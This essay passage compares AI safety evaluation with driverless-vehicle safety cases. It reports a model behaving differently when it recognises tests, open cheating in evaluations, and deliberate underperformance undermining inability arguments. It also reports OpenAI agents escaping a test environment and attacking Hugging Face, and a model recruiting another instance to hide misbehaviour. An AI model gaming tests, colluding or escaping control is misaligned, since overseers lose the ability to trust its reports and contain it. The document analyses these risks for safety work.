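There is experimental evidence for such an effect. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent across a varied set of new tests. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert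 actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that detects such behaviour would probably detect worse. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to hide it. For a pedestrian detector, by contrast, fewer errors on a fresh test set indicate improvement.

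In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. People had written that rule, so investigators could look for it in the code. A trained model can develop such behaviour without anyone having written or intended it.

These models do, however, write out intermediate reasoning that people can read, unlike the detectors of 2012. OpenAI calls a model more monitorable if it states its intention to cheat than if it omits it. METR welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. The reasoning is useful evidence only as long as it reflects what the model will do, and the same condition applies to the verbal explanations that driving models give.

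### Safeguards that share a weakness

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone, and it now describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent or limit harm.

As with radar and camera, the value of the layers depends on how often they fail for the same reason. A monitor that is itself a trained model may overlook the same things as the model it watches. METR reports that incidents at OpenAI included attempts by a model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Road spray can weaken every sensor at once, but unlike spray, a model that actively tries to get past its safeguards can look for gaps between them. An estimate of the layers' independence based on ordinary operation would therefore be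 too optimistic for such a model.

The problem is unsolved even for machines without this tendency. Troubitsyna and colleagues found that more research was needed to identify common causes of failure when several learned components back each other up. They warned against claiming that the components are diverse without proof that they differ enough.

### Safety cases for AI models

Because each test leaves so much uncertainty, developers and researchers have turned to the safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless vehicles. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Later that year, researchers from Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and others published a template for an *inability argument*. The template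 starts with ways a model could help with cyberattacks, breaks them down into tasks, and uses tests to argue that the model can't do those tasks well enough to help.

Carmakers cannot argue that their product is unable to cause serious harm, because a two-tonne car can kill. For AI models, this argument can be strong as long as the model clearly fails at the tasks it would need to do to cause the harm. METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research is an argument of this kind. The argument weakens as models improve and score near the maximum on the tests, and a model that deliberately performed badly would undermine it from the start.

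OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

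According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers following the guidelines should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The veto resembles the requirement that a vehicle maker's safety management system assign responsibility, but all the reviewers described work for the company that wants to train the model.

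Outside assessors depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that rested on confidential information, so METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Car suppliers guarded the details of their detectors for similar commercial reasons.

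The acceptance criterion is as unsettled for general-purpose models as it was for emergency brakes. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify those that OpenAI has published. Because perplexity measures capability, it could determine when a company has to present its evidence, but somebody would still have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

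### How far vehicle methods carry over

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about safety cases for general-purpose models as nascent and want to rethink the foundations of such cases. They work at the University of York, and Habli helped develop AMLAS. Their definition ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". The main difficulty is that the developer of a general-purpose model has no single context to name, whereas SMIRK's safety case could specify the road, the speed and the weather.

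The objection is weaker when a company uses such a model for one purpose. If a hospital uses a model to sort incoming letters by urgency, engineers can list the hazards, set a limit on missorted urgent letters, and test the model on a representative sample. They can also keep staff in the process and measure how often the staff catch errors. Most of the work AMLAS requires makes sense here, although the hospital may have no access to the model's training data and little warning when the supplier changes the model.

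Safety engineers disagree about how much has to change even for vehicles. Some participants in the 2024 seminar argued that learned components should not radically alter established practice, because it already deals with whole systems. They thought it did need more rigour and better links between requirements and data. Others pointed out that engineers can predict how hardware and ordinary software fail because they have tested theories of both, but they have none for learned models. On this view, engineers should for now use learned components only where they can accept the consequences of failure, and learn from the experience. This restriction would rule out much of what developers already do with general-purpose models.

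The statistical methods apply to fewer risks than the analytical ones. Waymo can use human drivers as a baseline for its cars because crashes are frequent enough across a large fleet. There is no accident record for catastrophes caused by AI models, and thousands of harmless conversations are weak evidence about a rare and deliberate act. Hazard analysis, independent test data and records of failures in use don't need such a baseline. Developers of general-purpose models can adopt them now, as OpenAI partly did when it turned failures from internal use into new tests.
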